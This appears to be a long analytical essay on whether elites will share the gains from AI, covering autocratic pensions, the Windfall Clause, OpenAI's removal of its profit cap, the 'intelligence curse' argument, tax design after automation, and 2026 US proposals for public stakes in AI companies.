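A dictator who hands out cash cannot be sure that the recipients will stay loyal, and they cannot be sure that he will pay them again. Knutsen and Rasmussen (2018), in *The Autocratic Welfare State*, argue that old-age pensions help with both problems. The regime grants pensions to the groups it most needs, such as soldiers, officials or workers in key industries. Someone who has built up pension rights for twenty years has a reason to want the regime to last. The regime has a reason to keep its promise, because breaking it would anger all of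 these groups at once.

In data on 140 countries from the 1880s onwards, autocracies were no less likely than democracies to have old-age pensions, but their schemes covered fewer people. Regimes with pensions were also less likely to collapse. It is hard to tell whether the pensions helped them survive, since a regime that expects to last may be more willing to set up a scheme that takes decades to pay out.

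Russia's pension changes show which kinds of cuts people notice. In 2016 the government raised pensions by 4% after prices had risen about 13% the year before, and it stopped adjusting pensions for inflation for people who were still working. Few protested. In June 2018 it announced that the retirement age would rise from 60 to 65 for men and from 55 to 63 for women. Protests followed in many cities, and Vladimir Putin's approval rating fell from about 80% to below 70%. He lowered the planned age for women to 60, but the rest of the reform went through.

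### Universal or targeted benefits

Targeted benefits can last a long time if their recipients are powerful, as with the pensions of officers and officials. Benefits for the poor are more vulnerable to cuts. In the United States, the typical benefit from the main cash programme for poor families with children lost nearly half its value between 1970 and 1996, when Congress replaced the programme with a smaller one. Benefits from Social Security, the pension scheme that covers almost all workers, have risen automatically with prices since 1975, and an attempt to privatise part of the scheme failed in 2005.

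*The Paradox of Redistribution* (1998), by the sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme, found that rich countries which aimed benefits at the poor redistributed less than countries which covered everyone, because the middle class would pay for a large programme only if it also received benefits. Later studies found that this link was weaker or absent from the 1990s on.

Making a benefit universal raises the chance that cutting it will be punished, but it also raises the cost, so both sides of the condition go up. Paying $1,000 to everyone costs about three times as much as paying it to the poorest third. Each person may also lose too little from a cut to do much about it. Alaska's dividend was almost universal, and legislators still cut it by more than two-thirds. The people who received it also wanted the money for something else, which may have mattered more than the dividend's universality.

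### Ownership or yearly payments

A yearly payment continues only if somebody approves it every year, or at least doesn't cancel it. An owner keeps the income from property unless somebody acts to take it away. Taiwan's tenants gained this security with their land titles. Taking back property also alarms other owners, so the elite loses more by breaking its promise than by cancelling a payment, even if nobody goes on strike.

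But owners can lose their property by selling it. In 1992 Russia began giving nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, with a face value of 10,000 roubles. Inflation was severe, and many people sold their vouchers for a little cash or put them into investment funds that later collapsed. By the end of the decade a small number of businessmen controlled many of the most valuable companies. Growiec and colleagues want to ban the sale of universal basic capital to prevent this.

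A public fund keeps the shares together but puts officials in charge of the income, as in Norway and Alaska. The safest arrangement is probably a fund whose principal nobody can spend and whose payments follow a formula in the constitution. Governor Dunleavy of Alaska proposed such an amendment, but the legislature did not pass it. Legislators reasonably objected that a state that locks away its main source of income cannot use it in an emergency. Plans for an American public fund with stakes in AI companies face the same choice between protecting the payments and keeping the money available for emergencies.

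### The Windfall Clause

AI companies could also make promises before they have much to share. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI developers sign a binding commitment to give away part of any extremely large future profits. The share rises with the company's profits as a fraction of world output, in brackets like those of an income tax. The last column works through the paper's example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion.

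| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this bracket owed | Owed on $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 |
| Total | | $488 billion |

The company would keep about 90% of its profits. Because the rate never reaches 100%, the company would always gain by earning more. The money it shares would not have to stay in its own country, so the clause might do little for sharing within that country.

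The promise is attractive mainly because it costs a company little when it is made. If a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of such profits, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at about $650 million in present value. Discounting the payments from 2060 at their 10% rate gives closer to $1.1 billion. Either figure is small for a large company, and they argue that American courts would therefore let managers sign. They compare the promise to stock options, which cost little when granted and can be worth billions later.

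The same feature makes the promise hard to keep. A company that owed $488 billion a year would save that much each year by escaping the obligation. If it thought it had an even chance of getting away with this, the penalty would have to exceed $976 billion to deter it. By then the company would also be rich enough to hire the best lawyers and lobby for new laws. O'Keefe and colleagues hope that careful drafting and monitoring would stop some evasion, but concede that the clause probably cannot deal with a company that deliberately ignores its obligations. They also accept that taxation might be better overall, and present the clause as something companies could adopt sooner. No leading developer had signed such a clause by 2025.

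### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit in 2015, made a promise of this kind. When it set up a company to raise money from investors, OpenAI (2019) announced caps on their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. In the same announcement, OpenAI warned that it might update the arrangement "as the world changes".

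The caps differed by investor, and OpenAI could negotiate new ones. A forum comment, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, cites 2023 press reports, which OpenAI had not confirmed, that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would exceed 600 times after ten years, so the limit would have eroded much as Iran's payment did.

OpenAI then removed the caps altogether in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now own ordinary stock. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. The Foundation appoints the company's board, and will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

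As a simplified example, if the caps on all investors and employees added up to $1 trillion, the old rule would give the nonprofit nothing until the company had produced that much value, and everything afterwards. At $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the old rule and $260 billion under the new one. At $10 trillion, it would get $9 trillion under the old rule and $2.6 trillion plus the value of the extra shares under the new one. The new rule is better for the nonprofit below about $1.35 trillion and worse above it. So the nonprofit gave up the most in the case OpenAI had designed the cap for, in which AI produces extraordinary wealth for one company.

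Investors had more power over OpenAI than the future beneficiaries did. SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if the company had not converted, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* (2025). Earlier investors could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion plus interest if the nonprofit kept its control past certain deadlines, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* (2025). Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave another reason for the conversion. He said the cap on profits had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but that the cap no longer made sense.

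The attorneys general of California and Delaware could also punish OpenAI, because they oversee charities and companies registered in their states. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote that the company had made several changes after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general. The nonprofit kept formal control and got a large stake. It might have got much less if nobody had been able to block the deal.

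The OpenAI Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It received its stake only in October, so its giving that year is a poor guide to later years. It has promised $25 billion for health and for protection against AI's risks. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion for the Foundation, but it is not classified as one.

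Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could also sell its whole stake and still appoint the board through a special class of stock. They belong to a coalition that has campaigned against the restructuring, and they report that California's attorney general is still investigating the company. No household has its own claim on the Foundation's money. If the Foundation gave away very little for decades, the main people who could take it to court would be the two attorneys general, both of whom have to win elections.

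## The argument that AI removes the reasons to share

Elites tend to keep a promise to share when somebody can punish them for breaking it. Several writers on AI expect that one day nobody will be able to. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make the case most directly in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays named after the resource curse. Their argument comes down to four claims:

- Elites shared income with the public because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters.
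- AI will do what those people did.
- The people who control AI will then not need the public.
- Without that need, they will not share.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without supposing that anybody wants it. It argues that firms and governments hand tasks to AI one at a time because competitors that do so are cheaper or faster. In this account, the economy and the state have served people partly because neither could run without them. Each handover reduces that dependence and weakens voting and consumer choice, until even the people nominally in charge have little influence.

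In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might concentrate power, disputes the end point. He argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, the income still goes to whoever owns the capital, so a few people would end up with the power. Even this milder outcome would leave income within a country unequally divided.

Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, describe a feedback loop. Inequality gives rich people more political influence and makes everyone else angrier, which weakens democracy. A weaker democracy is less able to reduce inequality. Bell and Korinek think this could happen faster if workers were displaced suddenly, but that stronger unions, fairer taxes and limits on money in politics could prevent the loop.

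### Why elites shared

Being needed has helped workers win a share, as it did in Sweden and Detroit, but South Africa's gold mines needed hundreds of thousands of Black men and barely raised their pay for sixty years. Retirees in rich democracies are harder for Drago and Laine to explain, because retirees receive large benefits without being needed as workers or soldiers. In the United States, the average Social Security pension is more than $22,500 a year, and Medicare pays much of retirees' medical costs. Presidents of both parties have promised not to cut these benefits.

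Retirees do have votes, and about three-quarters of Americans over 65 use them in presidential elections, compared with about half of those under 25. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, add that Americans see retirees' benefits as earned by workers, which gives them political protection that other benefits lack. They also cite a German study in which long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, apparently because nobody expects a pensioner to have a job.

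Somebody who never finds work because AI does it would have a vote but no record of contributions. Retirees' pensions also come out of other people's wages. Payroll taxes provide about 36% of federal revenue, so they depend on income that AI may shrink. The example of retirees shows that a group can keep a large share after it stops working, but only in a country where most other people still work.

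Comparing autocracies can help test why rulers share wealth when they don't depend on votes. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference mainly by the threats each ruler faced. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during a rebellion backed by the communist government of neighbouring South Yemen.

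Some versions of the oil comparison leave out cases like this. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Oman. The evidence fits a weaker claim than the one Drago and Laine start from. The weaker claim is that elites share with people who can help or hurt them, whether by working or in other ways.

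### How much of the work AI can do

The claim that AI will do what people did looked far-fetched until recently. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

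That is a sixteenfold rise in about a year. The index covers only work that people can deliver by computer, not nursing, plumbing or warehouse work, and the best model still fails on most projects. Employers have not replaced people on anything like this scale, and American unemployment is still low. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that current models disagree widely about which occupations and industries are vulnerable, so they are not much help in forecasting which jobs will go.

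The economist Brian Albrecht objects to arguments that jump straight to an economy without workers. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, he notes that labour's share could fall from 60% to 30% and still be far from zero. It would reach zero if, for example, machines could replace people perfectly in every task, leaving none in which people have even a relative advantage.

However, the argument doesn't depend on labour's share of income falling to zero. A translator whose employer could switch to AI tomorrow has little holding power, even if nurses in the same country earn more than ever. Partial automation would leave elites needing some people badly and others hardly at all. They might then share generously with engineers, nurses and electricians but little with the rest. That would be closer to the Gulf's division between citizens and foreigners than to a country where only the elite gains.

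Drago and Laine also consider the objection that people will always want humans for some jobs, such as teaching. They reply that parents may well want human teachers, but that nobody powerful will have a reason to fund the schools. This reply assumes what the argument is supposed to prove, because parents with a secure share of the income from AI could pay the teachers themselves.

### A state without wage taxes

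States have also needed people as taxpayers. About three-quarters of American federal revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood (2026) in *The future of tax policy*. Korinek is an unpaid member of an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no say in the analysis.

Their longer paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, works out the most that a tax on wages could raise as a share of national output:

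*R* = *s* / (1 + *εs*)

Here *s* is labour's share of income and *ε* measures how much people cut their hours when their take-home pay falls. If *ε* is 0.5, a 10% fall in take-home pay makes people work about 5% less. A wage tax could then raise at most 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, 26% when it is 30%, and under 10% when it is 10%. All American taxes together now raise about 25% of output. With a labour share of 30%, a wage tax alone could only just replace them, by taking 87% of wages.

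Korinek and Lockwood would shift taxes from wages to consumption first, and to capital only later. A consumption tax at a steady rate reaches people who live on wealth as well as those who live on wages, and it doesn't penalise saving, since money spent later is taxed at the same rate. Raising all current American revenue this way would take a rate of about 37.5%. If the government paid out the proceeds equally to everyone, big spenders would pay in more than they got back. But high rates encourage evasion, and introducing such a tax unexpectedly takes part of the wealth people already have, so owners may see it as confiscation.

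A consumption tax would fail if AI systems ran companies themselves and reinvested nearly everything, because little of the income would ever become human spending. In that case Korinek and Lockwood would tax the capital directly, treating it like a forest, where harvesting more now leaves less to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4%. If the AI capital were worth $100 trillion and grew by 10% a year before the tax, the public would collect $4 trillion in the first year and the capital would still grow by about 6% a year.

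Dynan and colleagues estimate what would happen if the United States left its taxes unchanged. In the most extreme of their four scenarios, productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than official forecasters expect, unemployment ends up 2 points higher, and the share of people in the workforce 4 points lower. All the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of households. After thirty years the economy is about 35% larger than it would otherwise have been, but people who keep their jobs gain only through somewhat larger public services.

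The government would collect only about 15% of this extra income. Dynan and colleagues start from a tax rate of 10% on new investments that earn an ordinary return, and 28% on existing assets and unusually high profits. They assume the income is split evenly between the two kinds, which gives an average of 19%, and then subtract 4 points for evasion. If the government instead collected 25.9%, the average rate the richest fifth currently pay on all their income, the extra growth would cut federal debt by 94% of national output instead of 49%. The estimate depends heavily on the even split, which nobody can yet check.

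Governments could therefore still raise money after wages had shrunk, but the net revenue would have to come from the owners of capital. A tax on spending would not make the state need the public again, because people who live on government payments would only be returning some of the state's own money. This supports Drago and Laine's claim about whom rulers would need.

Drago and Laine suggest watching for this change in government revenue. Taxes on companies provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries began to rely on company taxes the way these states rely on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse has begun. But Norway is one of their examples, so relying on a few companies need not lead a state to neglect its people.

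Economists disagree about when to act. *Position* proposes taxing tokens, the units of text that AI models process, before governments lose their interest in citizens. Korinek and Lockwood accept such a tax on consumers' use of AI, but they think taxing chips or robots now would discourage investment that raises output. Like Dynan and colleagues, they see advantages in public ownership of shares. Companies try hard to avoid tax because it leaves more money for shareholders, and a government that owns shares benefits too.

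Weinzierl (2025), commenting on Korinek and Lockwood's paper, is more hopeful that tax systems will adapt. He points out that earlier economic shifts led to the welfare state, the personal income tax and value added tax, though sometimes late. But Bismarck introduced his insurance laws in response to a growing workers' movement, and income tax rates rose furthest when states needed millions of soldiers. These precedents are weaker evidence of what governments would do for people they did not need.

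### Votes, land and competing suppliers

People without jobs can still vote. Davidson thinks a government could easily tax the income from AI at more than 50%, and that people would have time to understand the problem and respond because it would develop slowly. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, similarly expects that growth and capable democratic governments could soften the damage.

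Slow change can also make resistance harder, as it did when inflation reduced the value of Iran's cash payment. Dynan and colleagues quote the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argue that once most people lose their economic power, they will lose their political power too. On that view, only spreading the ownership of capital itself would keep power widely shared.

Oil states are the best evidence on this question, and where democracy is already strong they support the optimistic view that gains will be shared. Drago and Laine accept this and conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the resource curse. However, oil never replaced the soldiers and officials who carry out a ruler's orders. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will, so a president who ignored an election would need to persuade far fewer people.

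Control of land and permits gives the public less leverage over AI owners. Drago and Laine expect landowners and energy companies to earn more than ever, but most people don't own land that data centres need.

Competition among AI suppliers would spread the gains further by lowering prices, and would make it harder for any single owner to grow rich enough to dominate politics. But cheap AI is useful only to people who have money or something to sell, and it makes the workers it can replace lose bargaining power faster.

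No single company gains from paying people so that they can buy things, because those people would spend most of the money elsewhere. Drago and Laine think much of the economy could run without ordinary customers, because companies could trade with each other and with governments, and very rich people could spend on projects such as settling Mars. Dynan and colleagues, however, see a risk that total demand would fall short if income moved to people who save a lot. That risk would give a government some reason to pay people even if it cared little about them, but probably not to pay them enough to keep up with economic growth.

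### Do exposed workers ask for redistribution?

The vote protects people only if they use it to support sharing. The evidence from earlier waves of automation is mixed. Thewissen and Rueda, in *Automation and the Welfare State* (2019), used surveys from 17 European countries and found that people whose jobs were easier to automate were more likely to support redistribution. Baobao Zhang, in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), found that telling Americans about the threat of automation did not change which policies they supported. These findings are compatible, because years in an insecure job may change people's views even if reading a paragraph in a survey doesn't.

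Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where he works. Among those with jobs, a third most valued purpose in their work, 26% pay and benefits, 23% the company of others, and 17% status. People who worked mainly for the money were the most in favour of redistribution and of dismantling existing political institutions.

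The other groups reacted more sharply when they expected AI to harm their own industry. The steepest increases were in their pessimism about politics and their belief that the system is rigged. These are correlations, so gloomy people may just expect the worst from both AI and politicians. But the results fit a pattern political scientists have noticed since the 2010s, in which workers hit by automation have turned to right-wing populist parties, many of which do not want larger transfers. Jacobs thinks this happens partly because money doesn't replace what people lose with a job. One worker in five would refuse to leave their job even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary.

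Americans also disagree about what form sharing should take. Dynan and colleagues report a survey that asked 12,000 people to imagine a future in which robots and AI did almost all paid work. When asked for the best way to provide incomes, 39% chose a guaranteed public job, 31% a monthly payment to every adult, and 6% no general help, while 24% were unsure. So 70% wanted large-scale government support, but no single policy had a majority. Alaska's legislators cut the dividend while supporters of the dividend and users of public services were similarly divided.

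Dynan and colleagues note that an annual cash payment of $15,000 to everyone, slightly less than the poverty line for one person, would cost more than $5 trillion a year. That is almost as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. Many supporters of the payment might change their minds when they saw the tax bill, unless AI had made the economy much larger first.

### If output becomes vast

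One reply to Drago and Laine is that sharing gets cheaper as output grows. Laine granted much of this in an earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. He wrote that with strong enough AI, governments could afford a basic income, and that even if they did nothing, a few generous billionaires might be able to end material poverty. His main worry was that the people at the top would stay there permanently.

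In the earlier hypothetical economy, where output rises from 100 to 150 and then 300 while wages fall, weak sharing takes a shrinking part of the owners' income and strong sharing takes a growing part. Suppose the owners would lose half their income if they broke a promise to share and the public managed to punish them. That figure is invented, but with it we can calculate how likely punishment must be before the owners would rather keep paying.

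| Output | Owners' income | Cost of restoring old wage income | Chance of punishment needed | Cost of keeping workers at 60% of output | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 105 | 15 | 29% | 45 | 86% |
| 300 | 270 | 30 | 22% | 150 | Impossible |

As output grows, a smaller threat is enough to protect the weak promise, because the owners' income rises faster than the payment. The strong promise becomes impossible to enforce by threat, because keeping it would cost the owners more than certain punishment would. If AI makes a country several times richer, its public may keep a decent living standard while falling further behind the owners.

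However, elites don't necessarily share just because sharing is cheap. Equatorial Guinea's rulers could have ended the country's worst poverty with a small part of the oil money. Even a modest threat of punishment might have made them do so, but they faced hardly any.

*The Intelligence Curse* gives two further reasons for doubt. Neither greed nor competition between countries has a natural stopping point. For the second, Drago and Laine draw on *Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes and others, 2024), which argues that states must adopt whatever arrangements let them survive against their rivals. Bronze was scarce, so in the Bronze Age a small elite of charioteers dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm mass infantry, and economic inequality then fell. If AI is more like bronze, a state that spends a tenth of its output on its citizens may lose ground to one that spends that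 tenth on data centres.

It is uncertain how strong that pressure would be. Davidson points out that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so they could agree to limit the race between them, and AI might help them do so. Rich countries now spend much more than a tenth of output on their citizens while competing with each other, so weak sharing could probably survive a fair amount of rivalry. A country that tried to keep its people's incomes growing as fast as the average would give up much more.

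### Fear of revolt after automation

Rulers may still fear people they no longer need. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has appealed to this fear. Dynan and colleagues quote his warning to billionaires that if they don't support a good version of progressive taxation, "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob".

Acemoglu and Robinson did not apply their model of revolt to AI, but one can infer from it when such a warning would be realistic. If revolt has a chance *p* of success, the public expects to gain from it when *p*(1 − *d*) > 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is the elite's share of income and *d* is the share of income that fighting destroys. Concentrated income raises *θ*, which makes revolt more attractive. The table gives the chance of success the public would need for each of the three owners' shares in the hypothetical economy.

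| Owners' share of income | If revolt destroys half of income | If revolt destroys four-fifths of income |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Never pays | Never pays |
| 70% | 60% | Never pays |
| 90% | 20% | 50% |

If half the income would survive the fighting, the owners' growing share makes a once pointless revolt worth the risk when the public has a 20% chance of winning. Owners could make revolt less attractive by sharing a little. When output is 300, restoring the old wage income of 60 would give the public 20% of income, and the public would then need a 40% chance of winning for revolt to be worth the risk.

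Automated production probably raises *d*. After a traditional revolution, the same miners and railwaymen could go back to work under new rulers. Rebels who captured a data centre might find that its owners had deleted the software or cut off the power, and without a working data centre they couldn't run much of the economy. The public would also have lost the general strike, which for a century was its easiest way to put pressure on those in power.

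Automated policing lowers *p* because drones don't change sides as soldiers sometimes do. Revolts have often succeeded because soldiers refused to fire, as in the Philippines in 1986, when part of the army joined the crowds against Ferdinand Marcos. Drago and Laine expect states with advanced AI to detect nearly every serious threat early, so they doubt that revolt would make autocrats share. Rebels would have AI too, but with far fewer chips and no legal right to watch everyone.

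Better policing would also make dangerous years rarer, and in the model the public can rely on payments only if such years are frequent. A public that expected its power to fade should therefore ask for something that lasts, such as property or a constitutional right, instead of a yearly payment. It would have a better chance of getting this if incomes became very unequal before policing became very effective, because for a time owners would find making concessions better for them than the risk of refusing. If policing improves first, that period may never come.

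Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful. In *The Intelligence Curse* they call for AI that adds to what people can do, wider control of the technology, and institutions closer to ordinary citizens. Korinek and Lockwood cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that supports steering technology this way, for example by taxing robots so that firms invest more in tools for workers. Korinek and Stiglitz also find that steering stops working once labour has lost most of its value, so the policy would have to start while employers still need most people.

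## The bargain over AI in the United States

American employers still need almost everyone who works for them, so the public can still bargain for a lasting share of the gains from AI. In 2026 OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, President Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, all proposed that the public own part of the leading AI companies. They disagreed about how large the public's share should be and whether the companies could refuse. The plans were still proposals in late August, when Zuckerman (2026) weighed the case for them in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* In November, voters in several states voted on taxes aimed at the rich.

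### What each side can withhold

AI owners control models that the government wants and employ many of the people who can build better ones. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI without certain safeguards, and in February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Anthropic could afford to lose its government contracts, because by May its sales were running at nearly $47 billion a year (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026).

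Owners can also threaten to take their capital elsewhere. An AI developer's threat is fairly weak, because data centres take years to build and a company that pauses falls behind its rivals. Rich individuals can make a stronger threat, because they can move to another state within months.

Campaign money is easier to use. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Sanders has complained that it is hard to talk to AI executives because their companies can spend against opponents, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). But owners don't all spend on the same side. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want AI safety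 rules.

The federal government buys AI, controls its export and has begun to examine new models before their release. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review. Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, because it thought their safeguards were inadequate. The company had to withdraw both. The department lifted the controls on July 1, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

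The models were off the market for 19 days. Even if every Anthropic customer had stopped paying during that time, the company would have lost about $2.5 billion, which it could survive. But it had filed confidentially to go public that same month, according to Fortune (2026), and investors were unlikely to pay full price for a company that could not sell its best products. Officials also had a reason to settle, since they had sidelined two of the country's strongest models while promising to stay ahead of China. The standoff resembles Khan's game of chicken, and it showed every other developer that a voluntary review was backed by a threat.

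The public can refuse land and permits, strike, or vote. Data Center Watch, a research group, counted $64 billion of data-centre projects that local opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. But a developer can often move to a nearby jurisdiction. When the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre in August 2025, the developer pursued the project outside the city's control.

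Strikes work for workers who can shut something down. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts closed the ports for three days in October 2024, won a pay rise of about 62% over six years, and then got a contract that limits automation. Young software developers have no such power, because they work for thousands of different firms and few belong to a union. Lichtenberg reports that employment among developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen roughly 20% from its 2024 peak. So the dockworkers belong to the social foundation, while the people AI seems likely to displace first belong to it only as voters, and only if enough of them vote on this issue.

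### OpenAI's fund and Trump's partnership

Altman first offered the Trump administration shares in OpenAI in 2025. Semafor reported that he had in mind a cross between the Alaska Permanent Fund and Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children created by a 2025 tax law. In April 2026, six months after removing the cap on its investors' profits, OpenAI published a version of the idea in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. Under the proposal, a public wealth fund would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and its returns could go to households, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI also suggested taxes on the returns from AI and on automated labour, and a four-day working week.

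On June 2 Sanders called for a 50% public stake in the largest AI companies. Altman met that week with Sanders, leaders of both parties and administration officials. On June 5 Trump told reporters that companies might give the public "pieces" of themselves, which would make Americans partners in AI. He explained that if Americans benefited from AI, "they're gonna like it better". Supporters within the industry had in mind stakes of only 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

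Trump's officials disagreed on the design. Semafor reported in June that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. One advantage of accounts is that each belongs to a particular person, who would notice if somebody took it away. But Trump Accounts are for children, who cannot touch the money until they are about 18. If OpenAI and Anthropic each put 5% of their shares into the accounts, each American child would get a one-time stake worth about $1,900, while a 45-year-old translator without children would get nothing.

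Most of the industry opposed the idea. Executives at Microsoft and Meta rejected it, and an AI lobbyist told Semafor that no company would seriously try to carry it out, even those that had praised it. Liz Shuler, who leads the country's largest federation of unions, was also sceptical. David Sacks, who had recently left his post as Trump's AI adviser, warned that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". Trump had promised to call in the top 12 or 15 executives, but the meeting had not taken place by mid-June.

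### Anthropic's preference for accounts and taxes

In June Anthropic published its own proposals, including what it called universal pre-distributive capital accounts. These would give people assets in advance instead of compensating them after they lose income, with priority for those whose jobs AI threatens. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the main challenge would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits" (Fortune, 2026). If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, Amodei would consider a universal basic income, funded by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax.

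Amodei's capital gains tax differs from OpenAI's offer in who would make the bargain. A company can negotiate a gift of shares with the president, whereas a tax needs a vote in Congress and applies to competitors too. The tax would be the general kind that Khan expects owners to resist less. It would cost Anthropic nothing until Congress acted, so the proposal is weak evidence of what the company would agree to under pressure.

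A person familiar with the matter told Reuters in July that Anthropic and the administration had never discussed a government stake in the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* points out that this denial rests on an unnamed source and that Anthropic declined to comment.

### The 5% offer and the Sanders bill

On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. The stake was worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. Altman wanted every leading American developer to put the same share into a fund modelled on Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) cites a source who said the talks were very preliminary.

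The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that Trump has taken stakes in about 20 companies. The best known is 9.9% of the chip maker Intel, whose shares had risen nearly 400% by July. The government got that stake by converting grants Congress had already approved, and Intel needed the money. In contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic were raising plenty from private investors, and Axios expected that a deal with them would need an act of Congress. Republican senators such as Cynthia Lummis and John Kennedy had already objected. The 5% stake was still an idea in late August.

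The Sanders bill, whose text came out on June 18, would require any company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales to pay a one-time tax of 50%, in stock. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate their AI operations, and the bill contains rules against moving abroad to avoid the tax. The fund holding the stock could not sell it or bail out AI companies. It would pay out 5% of the average market value each year, partly as dividends to the public and partly for housing, education and health care.

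Sanders wants the shares to give the public votes as well as money, so that it could block decisions that might, for example, destroy large numbers of jobs. A seven-member board, appointed by the president with the Senate's approval, would control the shares. This could hurt the people it is meant to protect, because a president who already decides which models companies may sell would also choose who votes half of those companies' shares. Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, Sanders would have to introduce it again.

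### What a stake would pay each person

OpenAI and Anthropic are enough for a rough calculation. Anthropic sold shares to the public at a price that implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, and OpenAI has been seeking private money at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Together they would be worth $2.75 trillion. About 342 million people live in the United States. The yearly payment per person is

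payment = *V* × *s* × *r* / *N*

where *V* is the companies' combined value, *s* is the public's stake, *r* is the payout rate and *N* is the population. The middle rows of the table use the 5% payout rate in the Sanders bill.

| | 5% stake | 50% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the stake | $138 billion | $1,375 billion |
| Yearly payout at 5% of value | $6.9 billion | $69 billion |
| Per person | $20 | $201 |
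| Per person if the companies earned average profits and paid out all of them | $12 | $118 |

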